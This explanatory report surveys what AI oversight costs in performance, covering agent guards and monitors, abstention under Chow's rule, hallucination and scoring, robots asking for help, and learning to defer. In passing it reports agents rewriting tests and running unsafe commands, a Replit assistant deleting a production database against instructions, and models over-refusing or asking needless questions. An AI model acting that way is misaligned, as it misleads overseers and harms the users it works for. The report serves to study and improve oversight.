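# What oversight of AI systems costs in performance, and how to reduce that cost

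## What an intervention costs and how the cost is measured

Oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when something looks wrong. The overseer can be a person, such as a radiologist who checks a program's reading of a scan, or software, such as a filter that screens a chatbot's answers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a control and safety layer around a task, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for it in high-risk systems. Oversight reduces harm through *interventions*, in which a person or an automated overseer stops, replaces, delays or redirects what the AI system would have done. An intervention can prevent an accident, but it can also spoil or delay work that would have gone well, so preventing more harm with less loss requires measuring both effects.

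Interventions come in four main kinds. In *abstention*, the system declines to answer or act and nothing replaces its answer, as when a translation app shows no translation for a blurred menu. In *deferral*, the system, or a rule around it, passes the case to another decision-maker, usually a human expert. For example, a post office sorting machine sends an envelope with illegible handwriting to a clerk. In an *override*, the overseer replaces the system's decision with their own, as when a driver takes the wheel from a lane-keeping system to steer around a pothole. In an *approval request*, the system pauses before a particular action and proceeds only if the overseer agrees. A shopping assistant might fill the basket and then wait for its owner's approval before paying. The kinds can overlap in practice, since an owner who says no and picks another product has turned an approval request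 into an override.

### A difference between two runs

The *capability cost* of oversight is how much worse a system performs with interventions in place than it does on the same tasks without them. If the system completes 80% of tasks without oversight and 75% with it, the capability cost is five percentage points.

Many of the systems in question are agents, meaning language models that take actions through software tools, and for an agent "the same system" means more than the same model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) represents the configured system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which the agent acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates the task. The harness is the surrounding software that builds the prompts, holds the credentials and retries failed steps, and it also includes approval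 gates and monitors. A clean comparison therefore switches the gate on and off and keeps the rest of H, along with M, E and U, the same. If a firm adds a gate and upgrades its model in the same week, its before-and-after figures won't show how much of the difference is due to the gate.

Such comparisons have produced quite different results. *SkillGuard* (2026) tested a layer that denies an agent every permission not granted in advance. Over 124 runs, the layer reduced success on harmless tasks from 87.1% to 80.6%. Only one agent, Codex, did worse with the layer, while Gemini CLI and Claude Code did as well with it as without it. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a consumer assistant completed 70% of its errands without guardrails and 71% with them, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance in about 300 runs.

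The cost can be negative, meaning that the intervention improves performance. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested a coding agent on 100 multi-step tasks, each with one step designed to provoke bad conduct. The agent ran every task three times with a set of rules drawn from earlier failures and three times without them. The rules were added to the agent's instructions as guidance and did not block any actions. With the rules, runs with abnormal conduct, such as unsafe commands or rewritten tests, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and completed tasks rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. Dai and Wang name over-refusal, the needless refusal of legitimate work, as the main limitation of their rules. The net gain of 13.3 percentage points therefore includes some loss that a better design could recover.

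### Why ordinary logs do not contain the answer

A company that already runs its oversight in production has only the run with oversight, and not the one without it. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to compare an algorithm with its human loan officers. When an officer had granted a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. But when an officer had refused a loan that the algorithm would have granted, there was no repayment record to check. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

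An overseer that blocks actions creates the same gap. Nobody finds out whether a blocked action would have been harmless, whereas an action that passes and does damage will often leave evidence. Production logs therefore tend to contain evidence of the overseer's misses but not of its false alarms, which account for much of the capability cost.

Randomization gets around part of the problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves that a trial which assigns cases at random to two decision procedures can identify the difference between their error rates, even though neither error rate is observable by itself. In the loan case, random assignment makes the share of applicants who would repay the same in both groups, apart from chance. This share, q, is unknown. In each group, the share of applicants wrongly refused equals q minus the share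 who received a loan and repaid it, so q cancels when one group's figure is subtracted from the other's. If 60% of all applicants receive loans and repay them under the old procedure, and 64% do under the new one, then the share wrongly refused is four percentage points lower under the new procedure.

The method assumes that the outcome depends only on the decision, not on how it was made. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the assessment did not detectably change how often the judge decided wrongly. Researchers can make a more direct comparison with software agents in a simulator by restoring a saved state and continuing the same run with and without the intervention.

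### What the cost is made of

The most visible loss from intervening is good work stopped by false alarms. How much is lost depends on whether the agent can continue afterwards. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), five language models supervised agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. A supervisor could replace one irreversible action per run, such as a refund or a cancellation. Among 25 runs that were heading for success, the supervisors intervened in between one and eight. These interventions did almost no damage, because the agents generally went on to finish the job. If the supervisors had ended the runs instead, each false alarm would have prevented a task from being completed.

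A substitute action can also be worse than the one it replaces. In one of the failed runs that Canale and Soulis gave to models for diagnosis, the agent had issued a refund of 2.66 and later sent the customer an email that did not pass the final check. One model proposed changing the refund to 12.26. The agent completed the task in three of five attempts when it continued from its own refund, but never when it continued from the substitute. The override would therefore have lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points. Most of the other models found a helpful correction for the same run.

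Approval requests also delay work while the agent waits for its user. In SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection of real coding-agent sessions, agents spend 64.3% of session time waiting for their users, even with long waits capped at an hour. The median wait is 1.4 minutes and the mean is 39.5 minutes, so a minority of very long waits accounts for most of the delay. These figures cover every kind of wait, including the time a user takes to think of the next request, so they give only a loose upper bound on the delay from approvals. They do suggest that the delay from an approval request depends heavily on whether the user is available to respond.

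The overseer's attention is a cost even when the agent loses no time. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users of the web-browsing agent CowPilot spent 23.9 seconds intervening in a standard task, compared with 93.1 seconds of work by the agent. Their average answer was neutral when asked whether it had saved them time. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervising coding agents demanding even when their workload had gone down, and the study advises managers to count supervision as work. Some of this demand is avoidable. The models in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked a needless question on 82 to 93% of unambiguous requests, such as which draft to send to Sam when the workspace held only one. Needless questions can also reduce safety, because reviewers who face too many requests may start approving them without reading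 them.

Automated overseers use computing power instead. In the shop simulation, the two best supervisors also produced the longest reasoning. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced about 79,000 tokens (word fragments) per supervised run, roughly nine times as many as the weakest supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol. Five models are too few to establish that longer reasoning caused the better results. Delay also varies widely. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) reports average latencies from about a fifth of a second to more than seven seconds for two methods of checking an agent's actions against a policy. The method that was faster on two benchmarks was slower on a third.

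The least visible loss in performance comes later, through what the system learns. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) analyses a design in which a fast predictor scores candidate actions, a gate executes only those with high enough scores, and the predictor then trains on the outcomes. If the predictor wrongly gives a useful action a low score, the gate stops the action, no outcome follows, and the score stays wrong. If p(i) is the frequency with which candidate i comes up and e(i) is the probability that the gate lets it through, candidate i appears in the training data in proportion to p(i) × e(i) instead of p(i), and never appears if e(i) = 0. The remedy is to keep e(i) above some small minimum for every candidate, but in a safety gate this means occasionally executing an action that the gate had good reason to stop.

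### The trade-off curve

Two rates describe how well an overseer tells bad actions from good ones. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful or wrong actions that it stops, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless or correct actions that it stops. They usually rise and fall together. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied a guard that gives each proposed action of a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends every action at or above a threshold to a person. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also interrupts more safe ones. Measuring both rates at each threshold across the whole range gives a curve.

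The *trade-off curve* of an overseer design is the lowest capability cost attainable at each level of protection. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, so a setting with a lower capability cost also gives less protection. A better design shifts the curve, giving the same protection at a lower capability cost. Researchers sometimes compare designs by the area under such a curve, as in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a single threshold.

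For example, suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous and 9,950 are safe. Three reviewers examine all 10,000 actions, and each false stop wastes five minutes.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught | Safe actions stopped | Time lost to false stops | Share of stops that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 2%, or 199 | 16.6 hours | 18% |
| B | 45 of 50 | 0.4%, or about 40 | 3.3 hours | 53% |
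| C | 30 of 50 | 0.1%, or about 10 | 50 minutes | 75% |

B gives the same protection as A with a fifth of the delay. C causes even less delay, but it lets through 20 dangerous actions, compared with five for B. C saves time only by giving up protection, and A or B might get a similar result by raising a threshold. The last column shows the share of stops that were justified, a popular statistic that can mislead. C looks like the best of the three reviewers by this measure because it leaves out everything the reviewer failed to stop.

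A redesign counts as an improvement only if it protects at least as well as the original against the same threats. The threats must be the same because a catch rate depends on which attacks were tested. A guard that stops 90% of clumsy attacks does not match one that stops 90% of subtle ones. A drop in false alarms reported without a catch rate does not show an improvement, since any guard can raise fewer false alarms by stopping less.

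Real detectors sometimes differ the way B differs from A. In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that judged agents' behaviour caught 95.4% of the rogue runs with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, while a pattern-matching guard caught 86% with a false-alarm rate of 78%. Rogue runs made up 8.1% of the test set, so about 60% of the language model's alerts were correct, against 9% for the pattern matcher. The share of correct alerts falls as harm becomes rarer, and 8.1% is a high rate of misconduct for an agent in ordinary use.

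*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) measures how one defence for tool-using agents affects both task success and unauthorized outcomes. On clean tasks, success fell from 46 of 70 runs to 39 of 70 when the defence was on. On versions of the tasks that set up a conflict, unauthorized outcomes fell from 17 of 70 to 2 of 70. The runs repeat only 14 different tasks, so both results are rough, but they give a baseline for a later redesign, which would need to lose fewer than seven successful clean runs while keeping unauthorized outcomes at two.

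### The price of a missed harm

Average performance is a poor guide here because it gives a deleted database the same weight as a five-minute delay. If each of the 10,000 decisions in the example is scored as right or wrong, reviewer A is right in 98.0% of cases, B in 99.55% and C in 99.7%. With no reviewer, 99.5% of actions are fine. C again scores highest, but having no reviewer scores higher than having A, even though A stops 45 dangerous actions.

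Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent may behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, which barely affects the mean over many runs. They treat any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, much as aviation sets a separate target for catastrophic failures. One of their examples is an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

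Instead of setting a constraint, one can decide how many minutes of work it is worth spending to avoid one missed dangerous action. C saves about two and a half hours compared with B but misses 15 more dangerous actions, so it saves ten minutes per extra miss. Someone who would spend less than ten minutes to avoid a miss should therefore prefer C, which may well be right for trivial mistakes, and someone who would spend more should prefer B. No choice of value makes A better than B. Canale and Soulis found a similarly stable order among their supervisors. They deducted five points of success for every intervention, and the ranking stayed the same when they deducted 0, 10 or 20 instead.

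Turan's results depended much more on the penalties assigned to errors. A false alarm carried a penalty of 1, and missing an action that the guard should have blocked outright carried a penalty of 50. On 125 actions chosen to be hard, the policy with the lowest penalty sent almost everything to a human, and Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would have changed this result. The two kinds of error can also hurt different people. In D'Amour's lending case, a default hurts the lender and a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant, so the two would be unlikely to agree on a ratio.

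Even the count of missed harms depends on someone's judgment of what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers, who may not disagree in the same way human reviewers would. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe.

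## Declining to answer or asking for help: from Chow's rule to language models and robots

How harmful an error is also determines when a system should give no answer. Abstention is the simplest intervention to analyse because nothing replaces the missing answer, so the only performance lost is the correct answers the system would have given. C. K. Chow worked out the best policy in two papers, published in 1957 and 1970. The first was about machines that recognise printed characters, which can either guess at a smudged letter or reject it and leave a gap.

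### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and an abstention costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average and abstaining costs c. Answering is cheaper when 1 − p < c, which is the same as

p > 1 − c.

Chow's rule has the lowest possible average loss because it chooses the option with the lower expected loss in every case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the version for any number of classes, in which only the probability of the most likely class matters.

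With c = 0.2, the system should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. In a yes-or-no problem, it answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, "no" when that probability is below 0.2, and abstains in between. The exact probability often makes no difference. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, the decision is the same whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

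For example, suppose a machine reads 1,000 characters of three kinds, and c is again 0.2.

| Characters | Number | Probability of a right reading | Expected errors if read | Cost if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 0.99 | 7 | 140 |
| Worn | 200 | 0.85 | 30 | 40 |
| Smudged | 100 | 0.60 | 40 | 20 |

Reading every character gives a total penalty of 77. Rejecting the smudged characters lowers it to 57, but rejecting the worn ones as well raises it to 67. The best policy is therefore to reject only the smudged characters, which gives up 60 correct readings to avoid 40 wrong ones. This reduces capability by six percentage points, since the machine reads 863 characters correctly instead of 923.

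### Risk and coverage

Chow's rule needs a value for c, but people who disagree on that value can still compare every possible threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Geifman and El-Yaniv, describes a *selective classifier* as a pair of functions (f, g). The classifier f proposes an answer to each input x, and the selector g(x) is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers.

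In the example, the machine has a risk of 7.7% at full coverage. If it abstains on the smudged characters, coverage is 90% and the risk is 37 in 900, or 4.1%. If it answers only on the clear characters, coverage is 70% and the risk is 1%. Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk–coverage curve*, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). This is the trade-off curve for abstention. A designer can set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk.

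Each further rejection tends to remove fewer errors. In the example, the first 100 rejections remove 40 errors, the next 200 remove 30, and the last 700 remove seven. Chow found this pattern in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) finds it in its own setting too.

A threshold that gave a 1% error rate on past data may do worse on new data, because the past sample may have had unusually few errors by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm allows for this. Its user supplies a trained classifier, a sample of cases with known answers, a target risk r\*, and a small probability δ of missing the target. The algorithm ranks the sample by the classifier's confidence, tries a threshold, counts the errors above it, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It repeats this at other thresholds to search for the greatest coverage at which this upper estimate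 stays below r\*.

Collecting more labelled cases can allow a looser threshold for the same guarantee, so the system withholds fewer answers. At a single threshold chosen in advance, one error in 100 answers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 4.7%. With ten errors in 1,000 answers, that limit falls to 1.7%.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence while answering for almost 60% of the images. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's five best guesses. The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample, which is a strong assumption in some areas where people have used the algorithm, such as financial markets. In *Trading via Selective Classification* (2021), the system takes no position when the classifier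 abstains.

### Why a poor confidence estimate is expensive

Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities, which real systems have to estimate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. How much these errors hurt performance depends on whether the estimates still rank the cases correctly.

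If the machine's confidence scores are all too high but still rank smudged characters below worn ones, raising the threshold solves the problem. The risk–coverage curve stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

No threshold helps if the machine's confidence has nothing to do with whether it is right. Avoiding 40 of the 77 errors would then mean rejecting about 520 characters at random, including about 480 that it would have read correctly. With accurate confidence, avoiding the same number of errors meant losing 60 correct readings. Better confidence estimates can thus reduce the number of correct readings lost to abstention, even if the classifier becomes no more accurate.

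### Language models and the reward for guessing

Language models often answer when Chow's rule would have them abstain. This can produce a *hallucination*, a plausible but false statement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace some hallucinations to facts that appear only once in the training text. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once. Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this.

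Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

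The proposed remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in the question and mark accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above the stated threshold. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9, while t = 0 gives ordinary marking. This is Chow's rule with t = 1 − c, so his c = 0.2 corresponds to a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of 4.

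OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows how the usual practice of scoring by accuracy can favour the less reliable of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

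These figures don't measure how much abstaining lowers a model's performance, because they compare two different models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by running both models again. They asked the questions once as usual and once with a note that only right answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

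| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Abstaining lowered GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does at least a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good. The model still guessed too often for many purposes. It got only 43% of the ordinary questions it answered right, so if each wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, it would have scored higher by never answering.

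### Questions that have no answer

SimpleQA questions all have answers, even if the model doesn't know them, but some other questions have no definite answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give the dog. The model should ask how much the dog weighs.

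The benchmark draws on 20 datasets and mixes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, leave out a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user intends. For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels in 88% of a sample.

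Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and mainly measured *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models did hardly any better. In the Llama 3.1 family, average recall barely changed between the models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

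Training models to reason at length made abstention worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from. The reasoning models' recall was 24% lower on average, and it was lower even in mathematics and science, where they were otherwise more accurate. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Often the model invented the information missing from the question.

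The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it is not. This suggests that models fail partly because of how they turn their confidence into a decision, which may be easier to fix than missing knowledge. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards definite answers too heavily.

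They also tried a simple change, adding an instruction that described when the model should abstain. It raised recall without significantly lowering *precision*, the share of abstentions that were justified. However, precision doesn't measure how many good answers were lost because of the instruction. If 90% of abstentions are justified, going from 500 abstentions to 700 raises the number of needless ones from 50 to 70.

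### What abstention costs newer models

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four newer models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a consistency check. For the check, each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained.

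| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The shares of wrong answers are calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so rounding may have shifted them by a point. The check lowered the share of right answers by 3 to 13 percentage points, and removed roughly two to four wrong answers for each right one lost. It also used considerably more computing power, since each question needed a second answer and a comparison.

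Agreement between answers is an imperfect sign that they are correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers are not always random guesses, because models can reproduce common human misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception may well give the same wrong answer twice and pass the check. The paper also warns that automatic marking can count a right answer as wrong if it uses a name missing from the answer key. Withholding that answer would then be counted as avoiding an error.

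Stating the penalty in the question also helped. When the researchers told the models they would be scored by the t = 0.5 rule, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the check, and reached 0.30 with it. The other three models also improved with both changes. At penalties of 3 and 9, the models adjusted to the higher penalties, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

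This method suits exams better than ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that a model can hedge or leave out a doubtful detail instead of declining to answer. A developer who knows how people will use a product could write the threshold into its standing instructions, but someone would still have to choose that threshold.

More recent models have improved partly by answering more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, reported in June that Claude Fable 5 set a record on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers. The record came from a high share of right answers rather than from a low rate of hallucination. The system passed 9% of the questions to an older model, so the result does not describe Fable 5 alone.

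Abstention can still make a large difference in a later version of the ranking, which scores each model by the percentage of all questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a score of only 46, so it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 with an accuracy of at most 68%, so it got at most 14% wrong.

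Newer versions of a model do not always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions that it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. For uses where wrong answers do more harm than the net score reflects, the change made the model worse.

### Robots that ask

A household robot that is in doubt can often ask a person for help, which is more useful than doing nothing. Answering takes the person a few seconds and usually lets the robot complete the task, so the robot should ask at a lower level of doubt than would justify giving up. It still needs a threshold, because asking about everything would save the person no work.

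Ren and colleagues proposed a way of setting one in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). Their system, KnowNo, uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns scores of unknown quality into sets of answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes several possible next actions.
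2. The model gives each action a score between 0 and 1, based on how probable it finds that option.
3. Before deployment, people label the right action in a set of practice scenarios. For each scenario, the designers record 1 minus the score of the right action, which is large when the model gave that action little weight.
4. The designers choose an acceptable failure rate ε and find a cut-off q that covers slightly more than a share 1 − ε of the recorded values.
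5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action with a score of at least 1 − q. If only one action remains, it carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person for help.

For example, with 99 practice scenarios and ε = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th smallest recorded value. If that value is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a score of at least 0.25. If it is told to "bring the mug" and there are two on the table, it might score the blue mug 0.48 and the green one 0.41. Both stay in the set, so it asks for help. If the scores were 0.85 and 0.06, it would fetch the blue mug.

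The guarantee comes from counting. If the new situation comes from the same source as the practice scenarios, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the 90th smallest practice value. If it does, the set contains the right action, and the robot completes the task as long as the person answers correctly when asked and the robot can carry out the chosen action.

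Those conditions limit the guarantee. It may not hold in a kitchen quite unlike the practice ones. It also covers only the average over situations, so a robot could succeed 90% of the time overall while failing at most requests of one rare kind. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues apply the method to the whole sequence so that the chance of failure doesn't build up from step to step.

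The guarantee still holds with a poor planner, but the robot needs more help. If the model often gives the right action a low score, q rises, more actions stay in the set and the robot asks more questions. In simulated and real manipulation tasks, KnowNo met its targets for success while needing 10 to 24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. The redesign reduces the human effort that oversight requires at a given level of protection, at least for the kinds of ambiguity in those tasks.

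Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024) applied the same statistics to chatbots in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. They sample several answers to a question, have the model judge how similar the answers are, and use conformal methods to set a threshold for abstaining that keeps the hallucination rate below a chosen limit.

### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

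KnowNo allows a fixed failure rate, which is reasonable when a failure means fetching the wrong mug but unacceptable when a single failure would be catastrophic. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each 99.9% safe, has only a 37% chance of completing them all without a failure. If each action is 99.99% safe, the chance is 90%.

The usual learning algorithms try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which makes sense only if the agent can recover from any mistake, as Plaut and co-authors observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). They study an agent that, in each round, sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding *catastrophe*, meaning irreparable harm, and the goal is to maximise the product of these chances over all rounds.

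Their analysis assumes that an action the mentor recommended in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation. Without some such assumption, any new situation could involve a danger that was impossible to predict from the mentor's earlier answers.

The first result is that, even with this assumption, any algorithm will in general either keep asking the mentor about a fixed share of situations forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. This is because the mentor's behaviour may be too irregular to learn from a limited number of answers.

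The positive result covers mentors whose behaviour an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. For these mentors, Plaut and co-authors give an algorithm that asks for help when the action it is about to take has no close precedent among the mentor's answers. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which it asks approaches zero. Its *regret*, here meaning the safety it loses compared with following the mentor throughout, also approaches zero. If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of rounds, for instance, the agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. It would need less and less oversight per task without a corresponding rise in danger.

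This guarantee covers only safety, so an agent could meet it without achieving anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that must also complete a task, in environments where some actions permanently rule out others. It proves that an agent can approach the mentor's performance on the task while again asking for help in a share of rounds that falls towards zero.

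The main practical obstacle is the number of features that describe a situation. To have a precedent within a tenth of the range on every feature, an agent needs about 100 precedents for two features but ten billion for ten. The bounds on regret in the 2025 paper also grow exponentially with the number of features. The theorems show that safe learning with ever fewer questions is possible in principle, but they give no useful estimate of how many questions a real robot would need, because a camera image has thousands of features.

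The mentor's quality is another limit. The 2025 paper doesn't require the best possible mentor, but its agent learns only to do about as well as the mentor it has. The paper contrasts this with a result by Kosoy (2019), in which the agent can eventually outperform a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Both analyses assume that a mentor is always available, but human experts are often busy and handle some cases better than others.

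## Handing cases to a human expert: learning to defer and breast screening

Real experts make mistakes and have limited time, so handing a case to one is worthwhile only if the expert is likely enough to do better. Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it assigns the same penalty to every abstention, whereas the loss from deferring depends on how well the expert handles that particular case. In work on *learning to defer*, researchers train systems to answer some cases themselves and pass the others to an expert. Breast cancer screening, where AI and radiologists already share the work of reading X-rays, shows how this can turn out in practice.

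### The deferral loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe the system as two functions. The classifier h proposes an answer h(x) to each case x. The rejector r decides who answers: the system if r(x) = 0, and the expert if r(x) = 1. Let y be the right answer, m the expert's answer and c a fee for each consultation. The loss on a single case is then

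- 1[h(x) ≠ y] if the system answers, and
- 1[m ≠ y] + c if the expert answers,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The *deferral loss* is the average of this quantity over all cases. The fee stands for the expert's time and any delay, measured in errors, so c = 0.10 means that ten consultations are as bad as one wrong answer.

The best rule follows from comparing the two options for a given x. If the system answers, it should give the most probable answer. Call the probability of that answer p(x), so the expected loss is 1 − p(x). If the system defers, the expected loss is 1 − e(x) + c, where e(x) is the probability that the expert is right. Deferring is cheaper when

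e(x) − c > p(x).

Like Chow's rule, this minimises average loss by choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case. If the expert is never wrong, e(x) = 1 and the condition becomes p(x) < 1 − c, which is Chow's rule.

The expert may have information that the system lacks, such as a patient's medical history. The rule requires only an estimate of how often the expert is right on cases the system can't tell apart, not the information itself.

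For example, suppose a model and an expert face three groups of cases, and the fee is 0.10.

| Group | Share of cases | Model right | Expert right | Expert's value after the fee | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 85% | 0.75 | Model |
| Hard, group A | 10% | 60% | 95% | 0.85 | Expert |
| Hard, group B | 10% | 60% | 65% | 0.55 | Model |

Without any deferral, the system is right in 84% of cases, for a net value of 0.840. Deferring group A raises accuracy to 87.5% and costs 0.01 in fees, for a net value of 0.865. Deferring group B as well raises accuracy to 88% but doubles the fees, so the net value falls to 0.860. Deferring every case gives a net value of 0.740.

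The model is equally unsure about groups A and B, so a rule based on its confidence alone can't separate them. It can defer both groups, defer neither, or pick cases from the two at random. Deferring only group A needs half as many consultations as deferring both and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. This is the best policy when the fee is between 0.05 and 0.35. Below that range, deferring both groups is best, and above it the model should handle both.

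### Training with a substitute loss

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, each in the direction that reduces the loss. The deferral loss gives no such direction, because a tiny adjustment usually doesn't change the number of errors. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the same decisions as the best rule, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function.

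*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) gave an early surrogate loss for deferral. The system outputs a probability d of deferring, and its loss is (1 − d) times the classifier's loss plus d times the expert's loss. Mozannar and Sontag extended this to any number of classes and proved that the extended version is not consistent. The classifier's loss is logarithmic, −log of the probability it gave to the right answer, while the expert's loss counts errors.

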